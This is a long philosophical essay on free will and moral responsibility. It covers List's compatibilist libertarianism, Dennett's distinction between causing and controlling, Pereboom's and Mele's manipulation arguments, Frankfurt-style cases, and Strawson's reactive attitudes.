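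Steward thinks that both sides have misunderstood the word "could". If you take a wrong turn and later say that you could have turned left, you are remembering that the road was clear and that nobody was forcing you to go right, not surveying other possible worlds. Looking at nearby worlds also gives the wrong kind of answer. If Austin holes the putt in some of them, he *might* have holed it, but so might a beginner with no skill. If he holes it in most of them, he probably *would* have, which still isn't the same as "could". Suppose that Austin tried the putt only because a quacking duck gave him the idea, and that the quack then put him off. Without the duck he could have holed it, but he probably wouldn't have, because he wouldn't have tried.

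On her account, "Austin could have holed it" means that he had an ability that made success likely when he tried. This is a fact about the actual world, and it remains true "given conditions as they precisely were". Asking whether a high jumper could have won, given that he had a strained thigh, only draws attention to the thigh. So Dennett was wrong to correct Austin.

Steward thinks that determinism contradicts our everyday belief that things could have gone differently, and that we would need a very good reason to accept it. This seems too quick, because a deterministic Austin could be a good golfer, on form, with a short putt and a light wind, and her account of ability requires little more. She says much less about opportunity, the sense in which the driver could have turned left. A conflict with determinism is more plausible there, but to establish it she would need to show that an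 opportunity requires more than a clear road and nobody forcing the driver to go the other way.

### One physical future, several futures for the agent

Christian List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, wants to keep physical determinism and still give people real alternatives. He finds conditional accounts of "could have" too weak, including that of the legal philosopher Michael Moore. For a thief to have been able to do otherwise, Moore requires that he would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to, and would have chosen otherwise if he had wanted to badly enough. List replies that both conditions can hold even if the thief could not have wanted to badly enough. The nearest possible world in which he did want to might have differed from ours since the Big Bang, with no way to reach it from ours.

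List's solution is that determinism can hold at one level of description and fail at another. In a small version of his model, the thief's brain is in physical state 1 at noon. If a few molecules had been elsewhere, it would have been in physical state 2. In both states he is undecided and is thinking about his rent and the owner, so a psychologist would describe them identically. The laws of physics lead from state 1 to his keeping the wallet and from state 2 to his handing it in. The physical description is deterministic, since each state has exactly one successor. But in the psychologist's description, the single noon state, "undecided", has two possible continuations.

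List thinks the second description is as true as the first. The atmosphere may be deterministic at the level of molecules, but at the level of weather, a high temperature only makes a thunderstorm more likely. Likewise, social scientists explain why someone voted for a populist party by supposing that he had several options and chose one for his reasons. List argues that if a science cannot do without an assumption, and it is consistent with the rest of science, we should accept it as literally true, as we accept that electrons exist. He therefore concludes that people really have alternatives. He calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism".

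Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List gets this result by definition. In List's framework, a future is open to an agent if it continues the agent's *psychological* past, whether or not it also continues the actual physical past. But whether the physical past limits what people can do is exactly what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about.

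List argued that the Consequence Argument makes a category mistake by mixing claims about physics with claims about what agents can do. Birch replies that we sensibly mix them all the time, as when I say that I can try to stop a virus from spreading but can't stop it from mutating. He then builds a new version of the argument with one extra premise. The distant past, the laws of physics, and the facts about which physical states amount to which psychological states together entail that the man keeps the wallet. The man has no choice about any of the three, so he has no choice about keeping it. Birch's argument relies on the principle that nothing is open to an agent at a moment when physics rules it out. He allows that a compatibilist can reject this principle, but many will not want to.

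*No Easy Compatibilism* makes a similar criticism with a video game. You reach a point where you seem able to bring about either of two endings. Each ending would require a different string of code to be running now, but the two strings look the same on the screen. If you found out which one was running, you would realise that only one ending had ever been available to you. In the same way, the thief's brain was in state 1, not state 2. The article concludes that List's futures seem open only because psychology leaves out details, and that to get real alternatives he would have to give up the fixed past or the fixed laws, as older compatibilists did.

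List responds to the charge that the openness he describes is only ignorance. He says it is arbitrary to judge whether the world is really deterministic by its lowest level. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only particles are real. It is less effective against the video game example, because the player can believe that the characters and endings are as real as the code and still conclude that only one ending was available.

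List's view is closer to Dennett's than the word "libertarianism" suggests. He too considers worlds that differ slightly from ours in their physics, but in effect he includes only those in which the agent's psychological history is the same. This is more precise than Dennett's appeal to small variations, but it brings back the problem that Kane faced. If the thief's thoughts, wants and character are the same in both physical states, a few molecules made the difference, and nothing about him as an agent explains why he kept the wallet. Dennett also varies what the thief notices and believes, so his variations can show whether the thief would have acted differently for a reason.

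## Is being caused the same as being controlled?

Dennett thought that the past can cause a person's actions without controlling them. Even if he is right that the café thief could have handed the wallet in, because he would have done so if he had noticed the photograph of the owner's children, the thief may still seem to have been controlled by the past. If determinism is true, the state of the world before his birth was sufficient for every movement he made that evening. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to distinguish causing from controlling.

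A soldier aiming a rifle controls where it points. If he sees that he is aiming low, he raises the barrel. Once he has fired, nobody controls the bullet, and he can't redirect it if a child runs in front of the target. Yet the bullet's flight has causes all the way, including the charge, the wind and gravity. A guided missile's flight has causes too, but its guidance system keeps comparing its course with the intended one and correcting the difference.

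Everything that anyone controls therefore has causes, but many things with causes have no controller. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett had proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A controller must want something, and in practice it also needs feedback about B and some way to adjust it. The world of 1900 had no wishes about the wallet, could not detect whether the thief was wavering, and could not have corrected him if he was. Dennett concluded that the past causes us but does not control us.

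### The drone and its pilot

Dennett thought that the thief controls himself, rather than being controlled by the past. In Cashin-Garbutt's interview *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (2019), he described a thought experiment he was developing to explain how. A human pilot on the ground flies a military drone by radio, and engineers want to move all of the pilot's powers of control and decision into the drone. Dennett asked what they would have to put on board, and in what order, before they could cut the "puppet strings" and leave the drone autonomous.

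Engineers could transfer control of a drone from its pilot to its onboard systems in stages. They might begin with the reflexes that keep it level in a gust, then add navigation, the ability to tell a lorry from a school bus, and finally the judgement about whether to abandon the mission. By the end, the drone controls itself, though the same physical laws, deterministic or not, have governed its circuits throughout. In his 2017 reply to his critics, Dennett told readers to think of themselves as drones with onboard control.

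A drone that can only carry out its makers' mission still has limited autonomy. Dennett said the same of self-driving cars, which he thought would be more like slaves than free agents. A fully autonomous car could decide it didn't want to drive people around and do something else.

People gain their onboard control gradually. In a 2020 podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, Dennett said that parents eventually have to launch their children, who are then no longer "guided missiles". Until then, the parents watch where the child is heading and correct her. Afterwards she has to correct herself, using values she got partly from them. Dennett told Reason magazine that our responsibility for our values is neither absolute nor zero.

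In *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that "self-control" cannot mean overriding our own neurons. He thought it could only mean that genes and experience have given some people brains that make them behave as society expects. He is wrong to equate self-control with meeting society's expectations, since a dissident who keeps her nerve under interrogation has a great deal of self-control and does the opposite of what her society expects. He is right that self-control can't mean overriding our neurons, but Dennett never said it did. On Dennett's view, a person can be in control without being able to counteract every condition. In *Just Deserts* he quoted a line sung by the country singer Ricky Skaggs about being unable to control the wind but able to adjust the sails. A sailor who tacks into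 a headwind controls her boat, even though she didn't choose the wind and her neurons cause her movements.

### What Dennett offers in place of levitation

Engineers count a machine's *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways in which it can move. A robot arm may have one or five, and each needs controlling. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that a person has millions, because people can also decide what to think about, including things far away or long past. The thief can think about next month's rent or about how the owner will get home. But a degree of freedom is only an opportunity for control. A daydreamer whose thoughts drift to whatever they last saw advertised has as many of these opportunities as anyone else but makes little use of them.

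Using them well takes foresight, which Drescher's choice machines have and his situation-action machines lack. In the Reason interview, Dennett compared a situation-action machine to someone who looks up what to do on a list of rules in his wallet without knowing why the rules are there. He called a choice machine much freer because it chooses its actions based on its values, and its values based on what it knows.

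Since foresight depends on regularities, Dennett argued in the same interview that people have *more* freedom if determinism is true. If lightning follows laws, someone who has to cross a field during a thunderstorm may be able to learn when it is likely to strike and time their run, which they could not do if it struck at random. He thought people who dread "genetic determinism" are mistaken for the same reason. Because some of the effects genes have on our health are reliable, we can take precautions. If those effects were random, we could only wait, as in Russian roulette.

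This argument proves less than Dennett claimed. The runner needs to be able to predict the lightning, and a deterministic world may still be too chaotic for that. A choice machine needs reliable patterns in the things it deals with, which it can have whether or not determinism is true. The example does show that an orderly world helps self-control, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks causal order itself is the threat.

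Being predictable is less welcome when other people are doing the predicting. If a seller knows the most a house buyer will pay, the buyer will end up paying it. Harris had written that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett surprisingly agreed, but added that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would use them to turn you into a puppet, and for that you need to keep your thinking private. The house buyer, for example, only needs to keep her limit from the seller. Dennett thought that many people inflate this sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which would require indeterminism.

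Dennett rejects the idea that freedom requires exemption from physical causes. In his view, a free person looks ahead, controls her many degrees of freedom and prevents other agents from controlling her. Physical causes produce all of this. His opponents object that if we excuse people whom other agents control, we need a reason not to excuse everyone whose acts have sufficient causes outside them.

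### Four ways to make Plum a murderer

Pereboom built his *manipulation argument* around this demand. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum murders a man called White for selfish reasons. In each case, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

*Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (Pereboom, 2017) sets out Case 1 in full. Neuroscientists can use a radio-like technology to alter the state of Plum's brain whenever they want. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill. He would not have done so if they had not pressed it.

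Pereboom designs the case so that Plum still meets the conditions compatibilists usually set. Plum wants to have the desire he acts on, and it isn't irresistible. He responds to reasons, in that he would have refrained if some of them had been different. The decision fits his character, because he is often selfish, though he sometimes lets moral reasons restrain him. But Pereboom thinks Plum does not deserve blame, and reports that many others agree.

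In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life so that he will often reason egoistically. Years later, this leads him to kill White, without anyone pressing a button that day.

In Case 3 there are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in a community that encourages egoistic reasoning, and its training has the same result.

In Case 4, Plum lives an ordinary life in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature determine that he will reason egoistically and kill White, but his upbringing did not especially encourage selfishness and nobody set out to make him what he is.

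Pereboom challenges compatibilists to find a relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases. If there is none, the verdict on Case 1 carries over to Case 4. He assumes, roughly, that if two people meet the same conditions of rational self-control, and causes beyond their control determine both their acts, then whether those causes include a manipulator does not affect their responsibility. Pereboom thinks Plum is innocent in Case 1, and that the best explanation is that causes beyond his control determine his act, which is true in all four cases.

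### Ernie and the goddess

Someone may feel that the button in Case 1 simply breaks into Plum's thinking. Alfred Mele, a philosopher who has written widely on free will, devised an example without any such interference. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She therefore makes a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do the very thing that brings the event about. She never touches him again. Ernie grows up to be a reliable, well-informed deliberator. Mele's *zygote argument*, which John Martin Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, has three steps:

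1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele himself does not accept the conclusion. His argument has the same form as Pereboom's, and *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reduces both to two premises: (1) the victim of manipulation is not responsible, and (2) no relevant difference separates the victim from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. "Soft-line" replies reject the second premise, while "hard-line" replies accept it and reject the first.

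Diana's case also exposes a weakness in Dennett's account of control. She receives no feedback from Ernie and makes no adjustments, so by that test she launched him, like the bullet, and has not controlled him since. But she gets exactly what she wants from him, and could have had something else by making a different zygote. By the definition in *Elbow Room*, that looks like control. Engineers would agree, since they use the term "open-loop control" for devices that work without checking their results, such as a toaster that heats for two minutes whatever the bread looks like. Diana doesn't need feedback because, unlike ordinary controllers, she can foresee everything.

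Dennett could stop requiring feedback for control and require purpose instead. The past has no purposes, so it would still control nobody. But Ernie would then differ from an ordinary man only in that somebody once intended what he would do. Suppose Mary's neighbour has a son, Bernie, who grew by coincidence from an identical zygote in matching surroundings, and who reasons and acts just as Ernie does. If Bernie deserves blame, it is hard to see how a goddess's intention before Ernie was born could excuse Ernie.

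### Does the manipulator make a difference?

Dennett answered Pereboom in the same journal issue. He refused to look for a sharp line between the cases, just as he had refused to look for a first mammal. He then listed what matters for membership in what he called the Moral Agents Club. A member is well informed, has roughly well-ordered desires, is moved by reasons, is not under another agent's control, is punishable, and "could have done otherwise" in the sense that determinism allows. By "punishable" he meant vulnerable in ways that Superman, for example, is not.

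The comparison with mammals only partly answers Pereboom's challenge. It works against someone who takes thousands of tiny steps and demands to know which one mattered, but Pereboom takes three large steps, so it is fair to ask what changes at each. The fourth item on Dennett's list gives a better answer. In Case 1, the neuroscientists control Plum on the day of the killing and could press the button again if he weakened. In Case 2, they program him in advance and then leave him to act. In Case 3, his community shapes him less exactly, and in Case 4 no one is trying to make him a killer. Other people's control over Plum shrinks from case to case, so if such control matters, his responsibility can grow.

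In *Just Deserts*, Dennett added that the victim would no longer be under the neuroscientists' control if someone told him about the tampering. This is plausible if the victim can then correct for his unusual selfishness, as a driver can correct for a car she knows pulls to the left, but not if the neuroscientists can press a second button that makes him ignore the warning.

Another test removes the manipulator but keeps the same change in values. Mele describes Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who worked to make himself that way. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Many people would blame Chuck for his murders but not Sally for hers. De Marco and Cyr add Natalie,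 who was just as kind until a freak electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in the same way. She too deliberates and kills a neighbour.

Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie, although nobody controlled Natalie. So control by another agent cannot be the only thing that excuses. In both cases, something replaced the woman's values overnight and gave her no chance to examine or resist the change. Ordinary upbringing rarely works like that. A child argues with her parents, tries out their values and drops some of them. Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory includes a related requirement, that the process behind an act be the person's own. A compatibilist can name two differences between Sally and an ordinary woman, but neither helps with Ernie, whose capacities developed as anyone's do.

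### Recent work on the first case

Kristin Demetriou attacked the first of Pereboom's four cases. In his 2001 version, neuroscientists produced Plum's every mental state from moment to moment. Demetriou argued in *The Soft-line Solution* that the manipulation argument was untenable, and it is doubtful whether someone in Plum's position is thinking and acting at all. Pereboom's 2014 book replaced the constant interference with a single press of a button. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, considers the revised argument significantly weaker and thinks Pereboom did not need to make the change.

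The new version has not ended the dispute. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum still does not act intentionally when the neuroscientists manipulate him directly. It compares him to people whose desires cause their movements in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought of letting go so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire causes the man to fall, but he does not drop him intentionally. If Plum's killing is like that, we can't draw conclusions from his innocence in Case 1 about people who do act intentionally. But Plum deliberates and decides, whereas the climber's grip loosens before he has decided anything. A defender of the comparison has to show that the button spoils the deliberation itself.

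Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, offers a different explanation, that the neuroscientists *mask* Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons but don't remove it. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by keeping the glass from breaking when someone drops it. A paramedic in handcuffs likewise still knows how to save a choking man, and we don't blame him for failing to, unless he handcuffed himself to avoid having to help.

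Turyn argues that interference can produce a decision, and compares this to a golfer whose putt a gust of wind blows off course before a jet from a sprinkler knocks it back and into the hole. The ball goes in, as it would have if the golfer's skill had worked normally, but interference produced the result. Plum's decision in Case 1 is also produced by interference. Determinism does not interfere with anyone's reasoning in this way. Even if determinism is true, a person can weigh reasons without anything getting in the way, just as a glass can still break when it falls on stone.

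Turyn's proposal explains everyday excuses better than Pereboom's explanation does, because we already excuse people whose abilities are blocked, without checking whether the blocking was deterministic. Masking comes in degrees, so the proposal also makes sense of partial excuses. Turyn mentions a man who snaps at a friend because he is under great stress at work. But such influences are common, and if stress can mask someone's judgement a little, Turyn needs a way to tell interference from the ordinary causes that make people reason better or worse on a given day. The proposal also excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, where the neuroscientists only programmed him at birth. Anyone who thinks he is still innocent in Case 2 can restart Pereboom's argument from there.

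### Is determinism what excuses the victim?

If determinism explained why victims of manipulation are innocent, they should not be innocent when determinism is false. De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's examples to test this. Manipulators change Paru as they changed Sally, but Paru's world is indeterministic, and until the last moment she may choose to kill one neighbour, choose to kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills the first. If she is as innocent as Sally, then manipulation can excuse people without determinism, and libertarians need to explain why it does as much as compatibilists do.

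Pereboom can accept this result, since he thinks nobody has basic desert even if determinism is false. But it weakens his claim that determinism best explains the verdict on Plum. Perhaps bad luck in how Paru came to have her values excuses her. The argument would then lead to something like Strawson's Basic Argument, which doesn't depend on determinism. The test is less useful for Ernie's case. De Marco and Cyr know of only one indeterministic version of it, and it is hard to construct one in which Ernie meets the libertarians' conditions and still seems innocent.

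Several philosophers reject the zygote argument on related grounds. In *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, Huoranszki argues that a person's lack of control over how their zygote was formed undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions unrelated to determinism. Schlosser denies the no-difference premise in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) considers four interpretations of the argument and finds that none threatens compatibilism.

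The zygote argument faces a dilemma about why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. If the reason is that Diana planned his life, the argument doesn't extend to ordinary people, whose lives nobody planned. If the reason is determinism, the first premise assumes what the argument was meant to prove. An incompatibilist can reply that we may be sure Ernie is not responsible before we know why, as a doctor can be sure a patient is ill before making a diagnosis. That reply depends on how sure people are, and *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* (2022) argues that very few people share the intuitions the argument needs. The majority could be mistaken, but the first premise has little support beyond its intuitive appeal.

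### Blaming the victim

The most uncompromising hard-liner is Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person's freedom depends on what is going on in them when they act, not on how it came about. On this view, Plum is guilty in all four cases and Sally deserves as much blame as Chuck. Few people find that easy to believe about Sally, who was still a gentle person the night before.

Michael McKenna made the hard line more attractive by running Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with Case 4, the ordinary man in a deterministic world. An open-minded inquirer should at first be undecided about whether this man is responsible, since that is the question at issue. If, as Pereboom himself argues, no relevant difference separates neighbouring cases, she should then also be undecided about Case 3, Case 2 and finally Case 1.

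McKenna also points to real people who change suddenly without planning to, such as some new parents and religious converts. We usually still hold converts responsible even if their values changed in a week. He explains our uncertainty about Plum by saying that our intuitions developed along with ordinary practices and become unreliable in very different settings. This seems reasonable for cases involving goddesses but less convincing for Sally, who was tampered with while she slept, because ordinary practices already recognise that kind of excuse when someone's drink has been drugged.

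Montminy and Tinney, who are also hard-liners, hold that Plum is to blame in Case 1, but less than usual, because the button makes it harder for him to do the right thing. He refrains in only a small proportion of the nearby possible worlds where he could gain by killing. This view fits Dennett's broad method of judging what someone could have done, and it shows how a compatibilist can treat manipulation as reducing blame without removing it.

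McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson also argue that manipulated people still seem free when we consider things from their own perspective. D. Moore argues against giving that perspective so much weight. Moore's position is stronger, because Plum's reasoning may seem the same to him whether or not anyone has pressed the button, so we cannot use his perspective to decide whether the button matters.

For Ernie, though, the hard line seems right. Like Bernie, he has had a whole life to form, test and revise his values, and his abilities are as good as Bernie's. Philosophers can take a soft line on some cases and a hard line on others, and De Marco and Cyr note that many do. Dennett's emphasis on competence also supports treating the cases differently. It gives him grounds to excuse someone whom others are controlling but still blame Ernie, who controls himself even if a goddess hoped he would act as he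 did.

### Where Dennett and Pereboom part

Pereboom agrees with Dennett that determined people shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways, and he does not claim that the past controls them. He uses Plum to argue that people's control over their actions is not enough for basic desert. He grants that Plum has the general ability to refrain from killing, but asks whether Plum could have exercised it on that occasion. Dennett replied that we should not ask this, because we would learn nothing about Plum's competence or character from the answer, as with an exact replay of Austin's putt, but that we can sensibly ask whether something impaired Plum's self-control on the day.

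Dennett's conditions for responsibility exclude anyone under another agent's control, so he does not need to argue that Plum is guilty in Case 1. His dispute with Pereboom is over the no-difference premise, and in particular over whether control by another agent affects a person's responsibility.

This difference matters a great deal if blame is partly a way of influencing whoever controls the action. Reproaching Plum achieves little while the neuroscientists are manipulating him, and they are the ones who should answer for what he does. In Case 4, only Plum can take in the reproach and act on it next time. The difference matters much less if blame has to rest on what Plum deserves apart from any such purpose, because in both cases the causes of his selfishness go back to things he never chose. Dennett can therefore reject the premise for the kind of responsibility he defended. Pereboom can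 keep it for basic desert, and Dennett replied by asking why anyone should want that.

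## What do other compatibilists say freedom requires?

Dennett could excuse Plum in Case 1 because other people were controlling him. It is harder to decide whether to excuse someone who seems to be controlled by their own desires. Suppose Nadia is addicted to opioid painkillers and takes sixty euros from her sister's purse to buy more. Nobody has threatened her or tampered with her brain. She wants the pills, knows how to get them, and waits until her sister is in the shower. Compatibilists agree that Nadia could be to blame even if determinism is true, but they disagree about what would make her blameworthy.

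### Doing what you want

Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants to do. David Hume held a similar view in the eighteenth. Determinism doesn't threaten this kind of freedom, since people in a deterministic world often do what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004, revised 2024) calls this tradition classical compatibilism.

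A. J. Ayer gave compatibilism a modern form in his essay "Freedom and Necessity". He argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that an action can be caused without being constrained. A man with a pistol at his head is constrained, and so is someone so far under another person's influence that he obeys without deciding to. Ayer thought that causation itself involves no compulsion, because to call one event the cause of another is only to say that events of those kinds regularly go together. In his view, people mistake causation for compulsion because they model it on one person's power over another. Dennett makes much the same point when he distinguishes causing from controlling, but his distinction doesn't depend on Ayer's view that causation is only regularity.

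Nadia is free by Hobbes's standard, because nothing stopped her. Ayer, however, thought a kleptomaniac is not free when he steals, because he would steal even if he resolved not to, whereas an ordinary thief who resolved not to steal could refrain. If Nadia would have taken the money even after resolving to leave it alone, she is like the kleptomaniac. But her craving may instead have influenced her decision to steal, which she then carried out, and Ayer's comparison doesn't cover that case. Chisholm thought that a desire could excuse someone as fully as an outside force could, and compared a weak-willed man to a dam that breaks in a flood.

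Isaiah Berlin, quoted in Watson's "Free Agency" (1975), challenged compatibilists by asking what reason a determinist could have for blaming ordinary people that would not apply equally to kleptomaniacs and alcoholics. Anyone who defines freedom simply as doing what you want has no answer, because the alcoholic wants the drink.

### Responsible without an alternative

Classical compatibilists and their opponents mostly agreed that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

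Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones has decided to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, we excuse him. If he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts only for the reasons he already had, we hold him as responsible as if there had been no threat. Frankfurt concluded that coercion excuses people only when it explains why they acted, and that the lack of another option is not what excuses them.

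A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and suffer the penalty. So Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide for it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

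Frankfurt later gave an example with a dormant addiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reproduces. In a version with Nadia, suppose she doesn't yet know that she is addicted, and takes the money because she enjoys the pills and thinks her sister can spare it. If she hadn't decided to take it, a craving would have forced her to. She didn't need forcing, so the craving played no part in the theft, and it is hard to see why it should excuse her.

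Robert Kane, David Widerker and others answered with a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt had suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something has determined his decision in advance, and a libertarian will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide the other way, so he has an alternative.

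Fischer grants for the sake of argument that the sign guarantees the decision and that Jones may not be responsible. But he replies that Black cannot be what excuses Jones, because Black did nothing. Pereboom prefers a case without determinism, in which Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Joe will decide against it only if a strong moral reason comes to mind, and even then he might claim it. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe choose to cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, although one could have at any moment, and he cheats without the device's help. In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style Cases* (1998), Mele and Robb also tried to build an example that escapes the dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes the same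 decision by himself at that moment. Black needs no sign, but he must block every other decision in Jones's brain, and critics say this amounts to determining what Jones decides.

Pereboom's example seems the best of these. Joe had one small alternative, since a moral reason might have occurred to him, and the device would then have caused the fraud. But he had no idea that thinking about morality would free him from blame, so this alternative can hardly be what makes him responsible.

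Even a successful example would not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer pointed out that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's conclusion. Black removes Jones's alternatives without affecting what he does, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws remove people's alternatives by producing what they do. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's whole strategy is a mistake and that his stories should not persuade anyone who starts with the common-sense principle. Some compatibilists keep the principle but interpret it as requiring only a general ability, which Jones retains as long as Black does nothing.

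In his 1984 paper "I Could Not Have Done Otherwise—So What?", Dennett complained that Frankfurt had not been ambitious enough. He thought Frankfurt's exotic cases would not change people's views about ordinary ones. He offered himself as an ordinary case. He could not have brought himself to torture an innocent person for money, and he saw no reason why this should make him any less responsible for refusing.

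Frankfurt's cases are also awkward for Dennett's broad method of judging what someone could have done. While Black is on watch, small changes in what Jones notices or believes would not lead him to do anything else. By that method, Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Dennett could leave Black out when he varies the circumstances. This makes sense if he wants to judge Jones's competence, but then "he could have done otherwise" describes that competence and doesn't imply that Jones had another option that day.

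### Wanting the desires you act on

Frankfurt's second contribution, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), offers an answer to Berlin. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as take a pill. A *second-order* desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave a drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. People can also want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. He used "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and held that a person's will is free if she is free to have the will she wants.

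Frankfurt described three people with the same irresistible addiction. The *unwilling addict* hates his craving and fights it, and when it wins, he can truthfully say it moved him against his will. The *wanton* also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins, so Frankfurt didn't consider him a person in the full sense. The *willing addict* is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he approved or not. But Frankfurt thought he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

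On this account, it matters a great deal whether Nadia wants her craving to move her to act. If she hates the craving, the theft is in an important sense not hers. This lets Frankfurt distinguish her from an ordinary thief without mentioning determinism. But she may hate the craving and still have been able to resist it that evening, in which case her disapproval doesn't seem enough to excuse her. Research by Neil Levy and Hanna Pickard, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that actual addictions are not irresistible, so real addicts may often be in this position.

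Another objection, from Watson, is that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding one to Nadia's conflict doesn't explain why that desire, rather than one of the others, represents what she herself wants. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires does. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and argued that when someone identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson answered that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or relies on the commitment alone to explain why the desire represents what the person wants, in which case the orders of desire are unnecessary.

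Watson distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. In Watson's view, a free agent can act on what she values. Her values are the aims and principles she would defend when calm and not deceiving herself. They have a special claim to be her own, because she can reject some of them only by relying on other values she holds, and if she rejected them all, she would have no point of view left.

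If Nadia thinks, even as she opens the purse, that her sister's money is worth more than another evening's pills, then she is not acting on her values. But the same is true of anyone who gives in to an ordinary temptation. Watson conceded that his distinction does not separate compulsion from weakness of will or deal with brainwashing, which can change what someone values.

### Resentment and gratitude

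P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, started by asking what people are doing when they hold one another responsible, in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show us. We also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt when we have shown them too little regard ourselves. To regard Nadia as responsible is to be ready to respond to her in these ways.

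Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can make resentment inappropriate. Pleas such as "she didn't realise" or "he was pushed" change how we see the act but not how we see the person. If Nadia had mistaken the purse for her own, her sister would have had no ill will to resent. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child" or "that's purely compulsive behaviour", change how we see the person. We may then take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* and see the person as a case to manage, treat or train. We can still feel pity and even some kinds of love for someone we see this way. We can also fight him or negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

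Strawson argued that determinism supports neither kind of plea. It doesn't imply that everyone who causes harm does so in ignorance or reluctantly. He remarked that if nobody ever meant any harm, that would show universal goodwill. Nor does determinism imply that everyone is deranged or a child. When we stop resenting someone, it is for one of the ordinary reasons, not because we have concluded that his behaviour was determined.

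Nadia's sister will probably take both attitudes. She may hide her purse, as she would from a clever toddler, and still be hurt. Strawson noticed similar mixtures in parents, who treat children as responsible a little before they are, and in psychoanalysts, who suspend blame to help a patient reach the point where that is no longer necessary. His account of these mixed attitudes describes life with an addicted person better than Frankfurt's three types do.

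An incompatibilist will ask why compulsion excuses. If it excuses Nadia because causes beyond her control made the theft inevitable, then determinism would excuse everybody. Strawson instead held that compulsion excuses because compulsive people lack a capacity for ordinary adult relationships. He pointed out that children become responsible gradually, and thought it would be grotesque to suppose that their behaviour gradually stops being determined. This is a good argument, because when we wait for a child to become responsible, we aren't waiting for determinism to become false.

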